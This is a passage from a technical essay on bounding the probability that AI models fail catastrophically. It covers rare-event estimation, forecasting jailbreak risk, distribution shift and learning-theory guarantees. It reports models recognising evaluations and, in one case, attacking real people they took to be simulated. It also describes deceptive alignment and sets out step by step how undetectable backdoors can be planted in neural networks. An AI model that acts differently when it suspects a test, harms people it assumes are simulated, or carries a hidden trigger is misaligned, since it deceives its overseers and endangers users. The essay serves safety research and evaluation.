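The Alignment Research Center remains interested in methods that don't search for failing inputs, even though importance sampling did better in its experiments. Wu and Hilton, who did their work there, give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a number from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Importance sampling would estimate the probability of a given hash as zero, because it couldn't find an input that produces it. But the probability is easy to estimate without such an input, because every hash is about equally likely.

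The Center's broader plan is to follow the whole distribution through the network. The estimator starts with a mathematical description of D, such as the averages and correlations of the inputs. From this it derives an approximate description of the activations after each layer in turn, and finally of the detector's result. Suppose the detector fires only when an output is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, and the estimator finds an internal feature responsible for each, active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that the detector fires is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to estimate by testing.

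The weakness is again the assumption of independence. The Center gives the example of a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and whose second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. They always do, but an estimator that doesn't track how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent coin tosses and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. With 20 separate checks of this kind, it would estimate the probability that all of them pass at about one in a million, when the true probability is 1.

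Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 paper that takes this approach, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues. Its algorithms track cumulants, numbers that summarize the shape of a distribution, from layer to layer. On wide networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs, they can outperform random sampling, including for low-probability events. Trained networks are harder because training creates the kind of structure that independence assumptions miss.

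### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

Jones and colleagues measure the per-input risk of each query in a small set and forecast the highest value in a much larger set. This uses more of the information in each test, because per-input risk shows how close the model came to failing even when its answer was harmless.

The forecast estimates Q(n), the per-input risk that only one query in n exceeds, by extrapolating from the highest risks in the test set. The researchers convert each per-input risk q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises with q. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls linearly as the score increases. The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution behaves this way, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the maximums of many kinds of data approach that distribution.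 The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| One query in | Has a risk above |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
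| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that the tested model would output a specific harmful sentence, or a key word in it, because they could compute this without repeated sampling. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

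| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest per-input risk among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. In the detailed results, which cover test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, the figure is 72%. If that 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method gives no margin of error, so a developer with a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of those.

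The method also worked on a more realistic measure, whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's sampled answers contained the key information anywhere. In three-quarters of cases, it correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. In another experiment, the researchers varied the instructions that tell a model what role to play and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no test instruction had yet pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most needed. The bell curve's error in those cases was 18 points, so the method's advantage was small.

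No experiment extended the line by more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue up to billions of queries, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

### When the forecasts run low

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest risk only 34% of the time in Jones and colleagues' main experiment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that the method did much worse on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, it underestimated the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word.

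Their analysis separates three sources of error. The first is noise in the ten highest test scores, which tends to make the forecast too high when a line is fitted to ten points. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the risk grows faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if it grows more slowly. The third and most serious is kinds of input too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in use. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million prompts has a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100.

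No forecasting formula can predict a model's risk on rare inputs from its risk on common ones if the two are only weakly related, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, forecast the deployment risk from the test part, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. They allow only changes that lower the risk scores, since a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

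In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It helped less on the toxic prompts. Across all 40 held-out sets of prompts, the typical reduction in squared error was a factor of 3.3. In one case the researchers picked to illustrate a large error, the forecast for a small model went from 1.8 orders of magnitude too low to within 0.3 orders of magnitude. The training inputs still have to include the rare kinds, so the method offers no obvious protection against kinds of input the developer has never collected.

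### Nobody knows D

All of these methods give a probability for a particular D, but a developer doesn't know which inputs the model will receive after release. Users find new purposes for the model, news events change what they ask, and some users deliberately look for failures. The Alignment Research Center concedes that because of this distribution shift, its estimates "might be highly uninformative" about the chance of catastrophe in practice.

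How much a shift can matter follows from a short calculation. Let p be the risk under the test distribution and p′ the risk in use. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as in testing, then

p′ ≤ w · p

because each failing input contributes at most w times as much. A risk of one in a billion under D is at most one in a million in use if w is 1,000. But if D gives no weight at all to some input that users might send, there is no such w, and a p of zero is compatible with any risk in use.

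Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest building the test set from past queries or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. This is a sensible way to estimate D for ordinary use, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't anticipate changes over time. A trial release also exposes people to the failures the developer wants to rule out.

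The Center proposes to widen D instead. Adding random noise to the training inputs makes unusual ones possible, and at the extreme, a uniform distribution gives every input the same weight and so includes every failing input. But the probabilities then become extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of the 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token inputs has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁴. If the model fails on just one of them, and one user in a thousand sends it, the risk is 10⁻⁹⁴ under the uniform distribution but one in a thousand in use. The estimate would have to be accurate enough to distinguish 10⁻⁹⁴ from zero. Most of the failing inputs would also be gibberish that nobody would send.

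Another of its proposals concerns red teams, groups that try to make a model fail before release. A red team might use other AI systems to modify ordinary inputs or write new ones. Any such procedure defines a distribution over inputs, so the developer can estimate the probability that it produces a failing input, even if it never has. A red team that has failed a million times might still have a 10⁻¹² chance of success per attempt, which an estimator that analyzes the network could in principle detect. But this is a probability per attempt by that red team, and converting it into a probability per user query again requires knowing w.

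The Alignment Research Center wants such estimates mainly because of deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well during training so that it can act on them later. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* treats this as a special case of distribution shift, since the model looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use. The Center argues that even a model that is very good at telling the two apart would occasionally make a mistake and act catastrophically in a test. Catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident, so a harmless model should have a much lower probability of taking one, and a rough estimate would be enough to distinguish it from a deceptive model.

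The argument fails if the model waits for something the testers cannot produce. The Center gives the example of a deceptive model that expects to encounter a particular input x, which would be a good opportunity to cause harm. If the red team doesn't know about x or can't create it, the team cannot find out what the model would do. The model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually. The Center hopes to build estimates that use everything the model has learned about future inputs, but it presents this as a goal, not a working method.

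### When the model recognizes a test

A model that can notice when an input looks like a test doesn't need a puzzle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found that models often notice this. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

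Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests without a catastrophe, and the model writes in 9,600 of them that it suspects a test. If suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, the 3/n bound is 0.03%. If it does, only the other 400 tests are evidence of how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real, and the bound for that behavior is 3/400, or 0.75%, which is 25 times weaker. Even this bound assumes that the 400 tests resemble real use, and they could differ from it, for example by offering little opportunity to cause harm. The model might also have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

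The model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the tests unrepresentative only to the extent that the suspicion is more common in tests than in real use and changes what the model does. The 96% alone doesn't establish this, because the model might have the same suspicion in 96% of real conversations.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses some evidence on the second point from a different Anthropic measurement, which used tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI judge concluded that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the effect made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much. Without such estimates,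 a reader can't correct the test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Models can behave worse when they suspect a test, so tests do not always underestimate the risk. An incident in July 2026 is an example. During an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

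A model can harm real people because it mistakes them for part of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Tests that find no bad behavior are harder to interpret, because the bound of 3/n applies in real use only if the model behaves the same way there as it does in tests.

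## Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker does not draw inputs from D. Someone who wants a model to write sabotaged code tries many prompts and keeps whichever works, so it hardly matters what share of ordinary prompts would have worked. A bound that covers attackers has to hold for every input:

q(θ, x) ≤ ε for every x

Here ε is the largest risk the developer will accept. A bound that holds for every input also removes the need to know the distribution D, because if no input has a risk above ε, the average risk can't exceed ε under any distribution, however much real use differs from testing.

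For a model that samples its answers, ε can't be zero unless the operator blocks unlikely tokens. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so without blocking, every harmful answer has some chance of appearing after every input. Attackers can keep repeating their best input, so a claim about attackers also has to limit the number of attempts.

### Success when nature may do anything

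*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines success without an input distribution. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what it observed and did, plus a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle such as a human reviewer can judge any transcript, including invented ones. The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that developers have a right to expect the agent to handle them. In real use there is no time to ask the oracle, and one catastrophic transcript means immediate failure.

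Two numbers then describe how well a learning algorithm does: the probability of catastrophic failure, and the total reward assuming no such failure. Because the numbers are separate, a high reward can't make up for a catastrophe. The goal is for the algorithm to earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

The definition assumes that some policy is never catastrophic, whatever nature does. A commenter on the post calls this a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle looks only at outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophic outcome no matter what the agent does. The assumption is more reasonable if the oracle judges the agent's decisions, as the post's first condition requires.

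A developer with unlimited access to the oracle could meet the standard by brute force. Before each episode, the developer would run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until there were no catastrophic transcripts left. The process would end if the learning algorithm were competent, but nobody could carry it out because there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens.

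The practical substitute is adversarial training. A second AI system plays the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe, and the agent moves on to a real episode only after N such games in a row without one. This replaces "every input" with "every input that this adversary finds", so the adversary is a red team with its own distribution over inputs. *Learning with catastrophes* acknowledges that the approach has serious problems and probably can't work alone.

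### What a security definition leaves to chance

Cryptographers also have to deal with opponents who choose their inputs, and they usually assume that the opponent's computing power is limited. Digital signatures are a typical example. A signer generates a pair of keys, uses the secret one to sign messages and publishes the other so that anyone can check the signatures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the standard definition of security, which in slightly simplified form is:

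For every efficient attacker A, there is a negligible function negl such that, for every λ,

Pr [ A outputs a valid signature that the signer did not give it ] ≤ negl(λ)

The attacker sees the public key and can ask for signatures on any messages it likes before attempting a forgery.

| Part of the definition | How the definition treats it |
|---|---|
| The key pair | random |
| Random choices by the signer | random |
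| Random choices by the attacker | random |
| The attacker's program | the bound holds for every efficient program |
| The messages | the attacker chooses them |
| The security parameter, λ | the bound holds for every value |

The probability is over the keys and the two parties' random choices, not over messages. The attacker's program is chosen before the keys, so nobody can tailor it to a particular key.

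The security parameter λ is a number, such as the length of the key in bits, that the designer can increase to make attacks harder. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, such as λ³. A function is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it eventually falls below 1/p(λ) and stays there. For example, 2^−λ is negligible and 1/λ¹⁰ is not, even though 1/λ¹⁰ is far smaller when λ is 10. From λ = 59 onward, 2^−λ is smaller.

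The definition of "negligible" covers a family of systems that grow in size, and it requires the attacker's success rate to become small only eventually. A deployed model is one system of one size, so a negligible failure rate is compatible with any failure rate at that size. For example, an attacker who succeeds with certainty for every λ up to a million, and with probability 2^−λ after that, has a negligible success rate.

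Concrete security avoids this by giving numbers. In lecture slides from Purdue University, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker running for time t or less has more than an ε chance of breaking it. Their example for t is 2⁶⁰ processor cycles, which takes nine years on a 4 GHz processor but less than a minute on the fastest supercomputer. According to the slides, such precise statements are hard to prove, and hardware keeps improving.

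A similar claim about a model might be that no attacker using at most 2⁶⁰ cycles and 10,000 queries has more than a one-in-a-million chance of making it fail. A one-in-a-million bound alone doesn't specify how much compute or how many queries the attacker can use.

### A program that prints the answer

That claim, read literally, is false for any model that reliably fails on some input. The same difficulty arises for hash functions, which turn a string of any length into a short string of fixed length. Programmers rely on nobody finding a collision, meaning two different strings with the same output. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. Some short, fast program therefore prints a collision written into it. So the statement "no efficient program finds a collision" is false for every fixed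 hash function, even if no human could write the program.

Suppose a 20-token input makes a model θ fail every time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, writing down that input takes 313 bits. A program that prints it is only slightly longer and runs almost instantly. So for a single fixed model, limiting the attacker's computing power doesn't weaken the worst attacker, because an efficient program can simply print the worst input.

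Cryptographers traditionally solve this by adding a key. They replace the single hash function with a large family of functions, and define security for one drawn at random after the attacker's program is fixed. A program with one collision written into it will usually fail, because that collision works for few of the other functions. For a neural network, the claim would be about models drawn at random, with the training run serving as key generation.

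Rogaway finds this unappealing for a real hash function such as SHA-1, which the US standards agency NIST published as one fixed function. NIST never indicated that it had drawn SHA-1 from a family, and it isn't clear what the other members would be. The definition would depend on random sampling when "no random sampling ostensibly took place". It also doesn't match attackers' goal of finding a collision in the one function people use.

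The alternative is to say that nobody knows how to find a collision. According to the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance*, this is what people mean when they call a hash function collision-resistant, but it is hard to express mathematically. An ordinary theorem says that if an effective attack on a protocol exists, then so does an effective way to find collisions. For a fixed function this is empty, because such a way always exists, even if nobody knows it. Rogaway leaves human knowledge out of the definition and gives an explicit procedure that converts any attack on the protocol into a way of finding collisions. Anyone who knows how to break the protocol then also knows how to find a collision, so nobody can break the protocol as long as nobody can find a collision.

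Such a theorem is useful as long as the ignorance lasts. Rogaway notes that if people take another 100 years to work out how to factor huge numbers, a signature scheme whose security is tied to factoring by an explicit procedure is safe from forgery for those 100 years. For SHA-1, the ignorance ended in 2017, when researchers published a collision that anyone can now copy into a program.

The same difficulty arises beyond hash functions. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, argue that the standard definitions of concrete security are inaccurate because the algorithms that fit within a time limit are not the same as those an attacker can carry out. Koblitz and Menezes (2012), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, similarly object to the "non-uniform" model, which allows attackers to have useful facts built in without any account of how they were found. They call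 its use in practical security proofs "unnatural and undesirable".

A claim about attacks on one deployed model therefore has to be something like "nobody knows how to make this model fail with less than a given amount of work". That claim can become false when someone posts a working prompt, even though the weights have not changed.

### A model that fails on command

A model can pass ordinary tests and still fail whenever a particular person wants it to. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, so it can tell any customer how to guarantee approval by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

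Their simplest construction works as follows:

1. Divide the parts of the input into λ groups.
2. For each group, secretly choose whether the number of non-negative values should be odd or even.
3. Add a component to the network that checks whether the input matches this secret pattern in every group.
4. If it matches, output whatever answer one chosen part of the input indicates. Otherwise, output the original model's answer.

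An attacker who knows the pattern can make any input match it by changing the sign of at most one value per group. Any given input matches by accident with probability 2^−λ over the random choice of pattern. If λ is 128, the chance that any of a trillion test applications sets off the backdoor is at most 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The bank would report an error-free run and a bound of three in a trillion on unexplained approvals. That bound would almost certainly be correct for honest customers, but the company could still get any application approved.

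Someone who inspects this network can find the pattern and use it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the pattern with a digital signature. The network contains the public key and treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. A valid signature activates the backdoor. Without the secret key, even someone who has read all the weights and can see that there is a backdoor can't feasibly produce an input that activates it. Anyone who finds an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, without the key, has forged a signature, which is a statement of Rogaway's kind about one fixed model. This doesn't cover mistakes that the original model already made.

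Another construction hides the existence of the backdoor from someone who can read all the weights. It applies to a type of network with a single hidden layer whose first weights are random numbers. The company trains the network exactly as the bank asked, on the bank's data, but secretly replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden regularity. Distinguishing these from truly random numbers would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The bank could demand proof that the company followed the training procedure and still get a backdoored model, unless it also controlled the source of the random numbers. This backdoor is easier to steal, because the attacker activates it by adding the same secret vector to any input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the vector by subtraction.

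Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying that a model is robust, meaning that no small change to an input can make it fail. An efficient test that passed robust models and rejected backdoored ones would also detect the backdoor, which is supposed to be undetectable. For tests that only query the model, this argument covers every training method, because the signature construction works with any of them. For tests that also read the weights, it covers only methods for which someone can plant a fully hidden backdoor. The argument wouldn't apply to a training method that produced models together with a checkable proof of robustness, because no backdoored model could have a valid proof.

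The bank can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. One method adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's outputs, so that small changes to the input have little effect. This method requires an upper limit on how much the attacker will change the input, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a larger change. More noise also makes the model less accurate. Further training may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that the usual training updates leave unchanged.

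### The same weights, with and without a key

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the result to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. They also describe a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Although the key is well hidden, an attacker without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoored ones do.

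The backdoor is a secret change that the attacker can add to any input while barely affecting the output. It could make a model miss something it should detect. The attacker's advantage over someone without this secret grows exponentially with n/m, where the network's first layer compresses n input values into m.

If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, the probability distributions of honest and backdoored weights differ by roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is about 1% when there are 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs. No test can distinguish the two kinds of model by more than this, however long it runs. An unlimited search could find the bad inputs, but it would find them in honest models too. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that every model in their class contains pairs of inputs with unusually similar outputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find these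 pairs.

A bound over all inputs would therefore fail for every model in this class. A bound over efficient attackers would hold with high probability, except against a trainer who had planted a key. The two distributions almost completely overlap, so the same weights could come from either kind of training. Whether an attack is feasible then depends on what the trainer knows, so it can't be determined by inspecting θ.

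The class includes only networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Ordinary language models aren't built this way.

### A trigger drawn at random

A developer doesn't necessarily need to know whether a model has a backdoor. It might be enough to recognize a trigger, an input that activates the backdoor, when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1, all from a class that both players know:

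1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must disagree with f on x* but on no more than a share s of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can examine the function in full and has to say which case it is.

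A class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with at least that probability against every attacker. Christiano and colleagues explain that "attacker" is shorthand for all possible choices, so the method has to work for every D and every f, on average over the trigger, with the worst possible f* for each trigger. The definition for signatures also combines random and worst-case parts, but here the random part includes the trigger.

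Without that randomness, the defender can lose even in very simple classes, such as the functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, it could choose an f that answers 1 on the trigger and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input instead. The defender, given f* and the trigger, would see an ordinary-looking function that answers 0 on the input, just as in the honest case. Because the defender sees only one of the two functions, it could not tell that they differ on the trigger.

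When the trigger is random and the defender has unlimited computing power, the best confidence the defender can achieve depends on the VC dimension of the class, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best confidence is either 1 minus a constant times d × s or one half, which the defender can get by guessing, whichever is larger.

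To do this, the defender records the answers of the function it received on about 1/(5s) random inputs and learns a replacement function from them. With so few inputs, the chance that f and f* differ on at least one of them is at most about one in five. The defender repeats this many times and takes the majority answer of the replacement functions on the suspicious input. If that differs from the answer of the function it received, the defender raises the alarm.

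The proof bounds the chance of a mistake at about 15 × d × s. For d = 1,000 and s = one in a million, the bound is 1.5%. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, s would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻¹³ for the formula to guarantee a chance of a mistake of at most 1%.

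This method can take exponentially long. The other main theorems in the paper concern defenders with limited time:

| Class of functions | Result |
|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently | An efficient defense exists |
| Certain classes built from random functions | An efficient defense exists, although no efficient learning algorithm does |
| Decision trees of limited size, with uniformly random inputs | A defense exists that takes about as long as running the tree once |
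| All Boolean circuits of limited size | No efficient defense exists, under two cryptographic assumptions |

The result for decision trees shows how a defender can use a function's workings without relearning it. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at each step until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input follows any particular 20-step path with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

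Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and s is 2⁻⁴⁰. The trigger reaches one leaf in f and one in f*. If both leaves were fewer than 20 steps deep, the trees would disagree on more than a 2⁻⁴⁰ share of inputs, which the rules forbid. So at least one leaf is 20 or more steps deep. A random trigger has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf that deep in f, so the deep leaf is nearly always in f*. The defender therefore only has to count the steps to the trigger's leaf and raise the alarm if there are 20 or more.

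Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so the negative result for them matters more. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random and scrambles its code so that nobody can feasibly work out how it operates. The backdoored version gives the opposite answer only on the trigger, and the scrambling hides the change. An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing at detecting the trigger, though a defender with the secret key used to build the original function could detect it easily.

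ARC studies the game because of deceptive alignment, where training plays the role of the attacker. It says the basic difficulty is that an unconstrained adversary always wins, while a constraint on the adversary may be unrealistic. The random trigger is such a constraint. A deceptive model would wait for signs that it is no longer in training, and those signs are not drawn from D. Training a replacement model is also a doubtful defense, because if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, it might do so again.

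Methods like counting steps might work better, since they look for the mechanism that responds to the trigger, but few examples exist. An obvious extension to Boolean formulas flags inputs that cause a rare pattern at any point in the calculation, but it doesn't work. Thomas Read found a formula with a single trigger in which every pattern at every point has a probability of at least one in eight. ARC suggests changing the game to give the defender a record of the training process, which real developers have.

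### What the impossibility results rule out

These negative results support the objection that worst-case bounds are unattainable. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, says that current training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are good at improving average performance but don't give good worst-case guarantees. Filters have similar limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs language models for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

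But these theorems show that some models, designed for the purpose, defeat every efficient method, not that a given deployed model does. A developer who chooses the architecture, keeps the training records and controls the random numbers is in a better position than the bank. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce the exact construction behind the circuit result, but it takes a looser version of the problem more seriously because trained networks are already hard for people to understand.

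Letting an agent ask for help can also make a guarantee possible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each round. In general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, their algorithm eventually does almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts on its own when a situation is close to one it has already asked about, and asks otherwise.

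The mentor has to be available while the agent is working, which *Learning with catastrophes* rules out for its oracle. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, who may cause catastrophes too. It describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, so, as with "negligible", someone still has to work out the actual numbers for any particular deployment.

### Harms that nobody is seeking

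The other objection is that a worst-case bound is too strict. A model whose only failing input is one particular string of 20 meaningless tokens has a worst-case risk of 1, the same as a model that fails on a common medical question. If nobody is looking for the string, the chance that someone sends it is practically zero, so a developer who spent a year fixing this failure would prevent almost no harm.

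The plausibility condition in *Learning with catastrophes* helps here because the oracle wouldn't count a failure on an input that no developer could be expected to prepare for. Someone then has to decide which inputs are plausible. This is easier than specifying D because each input needs only a yes or no instead of a probability, but a mistake can exclude the input an attacker uses.

Another way to relax the bound is to limit the attacker's computing power. A string that causes failure then doesn't count against the model if nobody knows how to find it. This works for strings that are hard to find, but some searches need little computing power. A user who rewords a refused request until the model answers is also searching, perhaps without meaning any harm. A deceptive model would do some of the searching too, by watching for an opportunity.

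When a harm is accidental, such as a wrong drug dose in answer to an ordinary question, neither the user nor the model is trying to cause it. An average over realistic questions is then a better measure than the worst case, provided the developer has a good idea of what people will ask.

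## Probability over training runs

The recipe risk, R, averages the model risk over all the weights a recipe could produce. It suits decisions made before there is a model to test, such as when a developer chooses between two recipes or a regulator sets rules for many developers. If a rule allows only recipes with at most a 1% chance of producing an unacceptable model, and developers train 300 models a year under it, the expected number of unacceptable models is at most three a year. This holds even if the failures are related, because the expected number is the sum of the individual probabilities.

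Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, distinguish choosing a development technique from assessing a finished product. They think that knowing a technique works in 99 products out of 100 may be enough to choose it, since the successful products can make up for the extra work on the other one. This assumes that someone can repair the bad product in time, which is doubtful for a model whose first failure is a catastrophe.

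### The δ in a learning guarantee

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well programs trained on examples do on new ones, proves guarantees about training procedures. The standard kind is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In the definition that *A Generalization Theory based on Independent and Task-Identically Distributed Assumption* (2019) gives, a class of models is PAC learnable if some training algorithm achieves the following for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, given enough examples:

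Pr over training [ p(θ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here p(θ) is the chance that the trained model gets a new input wrong, ε is the limit on that chance, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that training produces a model that exceeds the limit. The probability that δ bounds ranges over the training examples and any random choices the training algorithm makes, much as the probability in a cryptographic guarantee ranges over key generation.

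A simple case shows where δ comes from. Suppose the algorithm chooses from N possible models and always returns one that made no mistakes on n training examples drawn from D. A model with a risk above ε has less than a (1 − ε)^n chance of getting all n examples right. There are at most N such models, so the chance that any of them does so is at most N(1 − ε)^n, which is less than N·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives the number of examples needed:

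n = (1/ε) · ln(N/δ)

With 1,000 possible models, an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, the algorithm needs about 990 examples. Lowering δ to one in a billion raises this to about 2,760, so it takes less than three times the data to make a bad training run 50 million times less likely.

A large N is a bigger problem. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. With an ε of one in a million, the formula requires about 10¹⁶ examples, far more than any developer could collect. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes better methods, which account for how much the trained model depends on its data. These have produced meaningful bounds for some neural networks but can also give vacuous ones, such as a risk of at most 1.

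### What a small δ leaves open

The guarantee limits how often training goes wrong, but not how badly. With an ε of one in a million and a δ of 5%, up to 5% of runs could produce a model that fails on every input. The recipe risk would then be about 5%, since in general

R ≤ ε + δ

A developer who wants a recipe risk of around one in a million from such a guarantee therefore needs a δ of around one in a million too.

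The guarantee also assumes that the training examples and later inputs are independent draws from the same D, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

The parts of training that the probability ranges over also matter. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* distinguishes three kinds of guarantee that limit the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new inputs. In the table, "coins" are the algorithm's random choices.

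| Guarantee | Averages over | Holds with probability 1 − δ over |
|---|---|---|
| In expectation | training data and coins | nothing |
| PAC-Bayesian | coins, for the data actually used | training data |
| Single-draw | nothing | training data and coins |

A bound in expectation has no δ, as *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) points out. The recipe risk matches the PAC-Bayesian average, because a recipe includes its data, so only the rest of the run varies. Developers would usually prefer a single-draw bound, because they want to know about the one model they train. According to *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022), single-draw bounds are the hardest to obtain.

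The value of a single-draw bound can depend on the weights that training produced, but its δ still describes the procedure. "With probability 95%" means that the bound is correct in at least 95% of possible training runs, and we can't tell from δ which runs are the exceptions.

### From the average run to one run

The obvious objection to the recipe risk is that it averages over models that don't exist. The run happens once, and people will use the model it produces. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about software and hardware in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), where they wrote that engineers want to predict the reliability of the device on hand but usually base the prediction on tests of other devices of its type.

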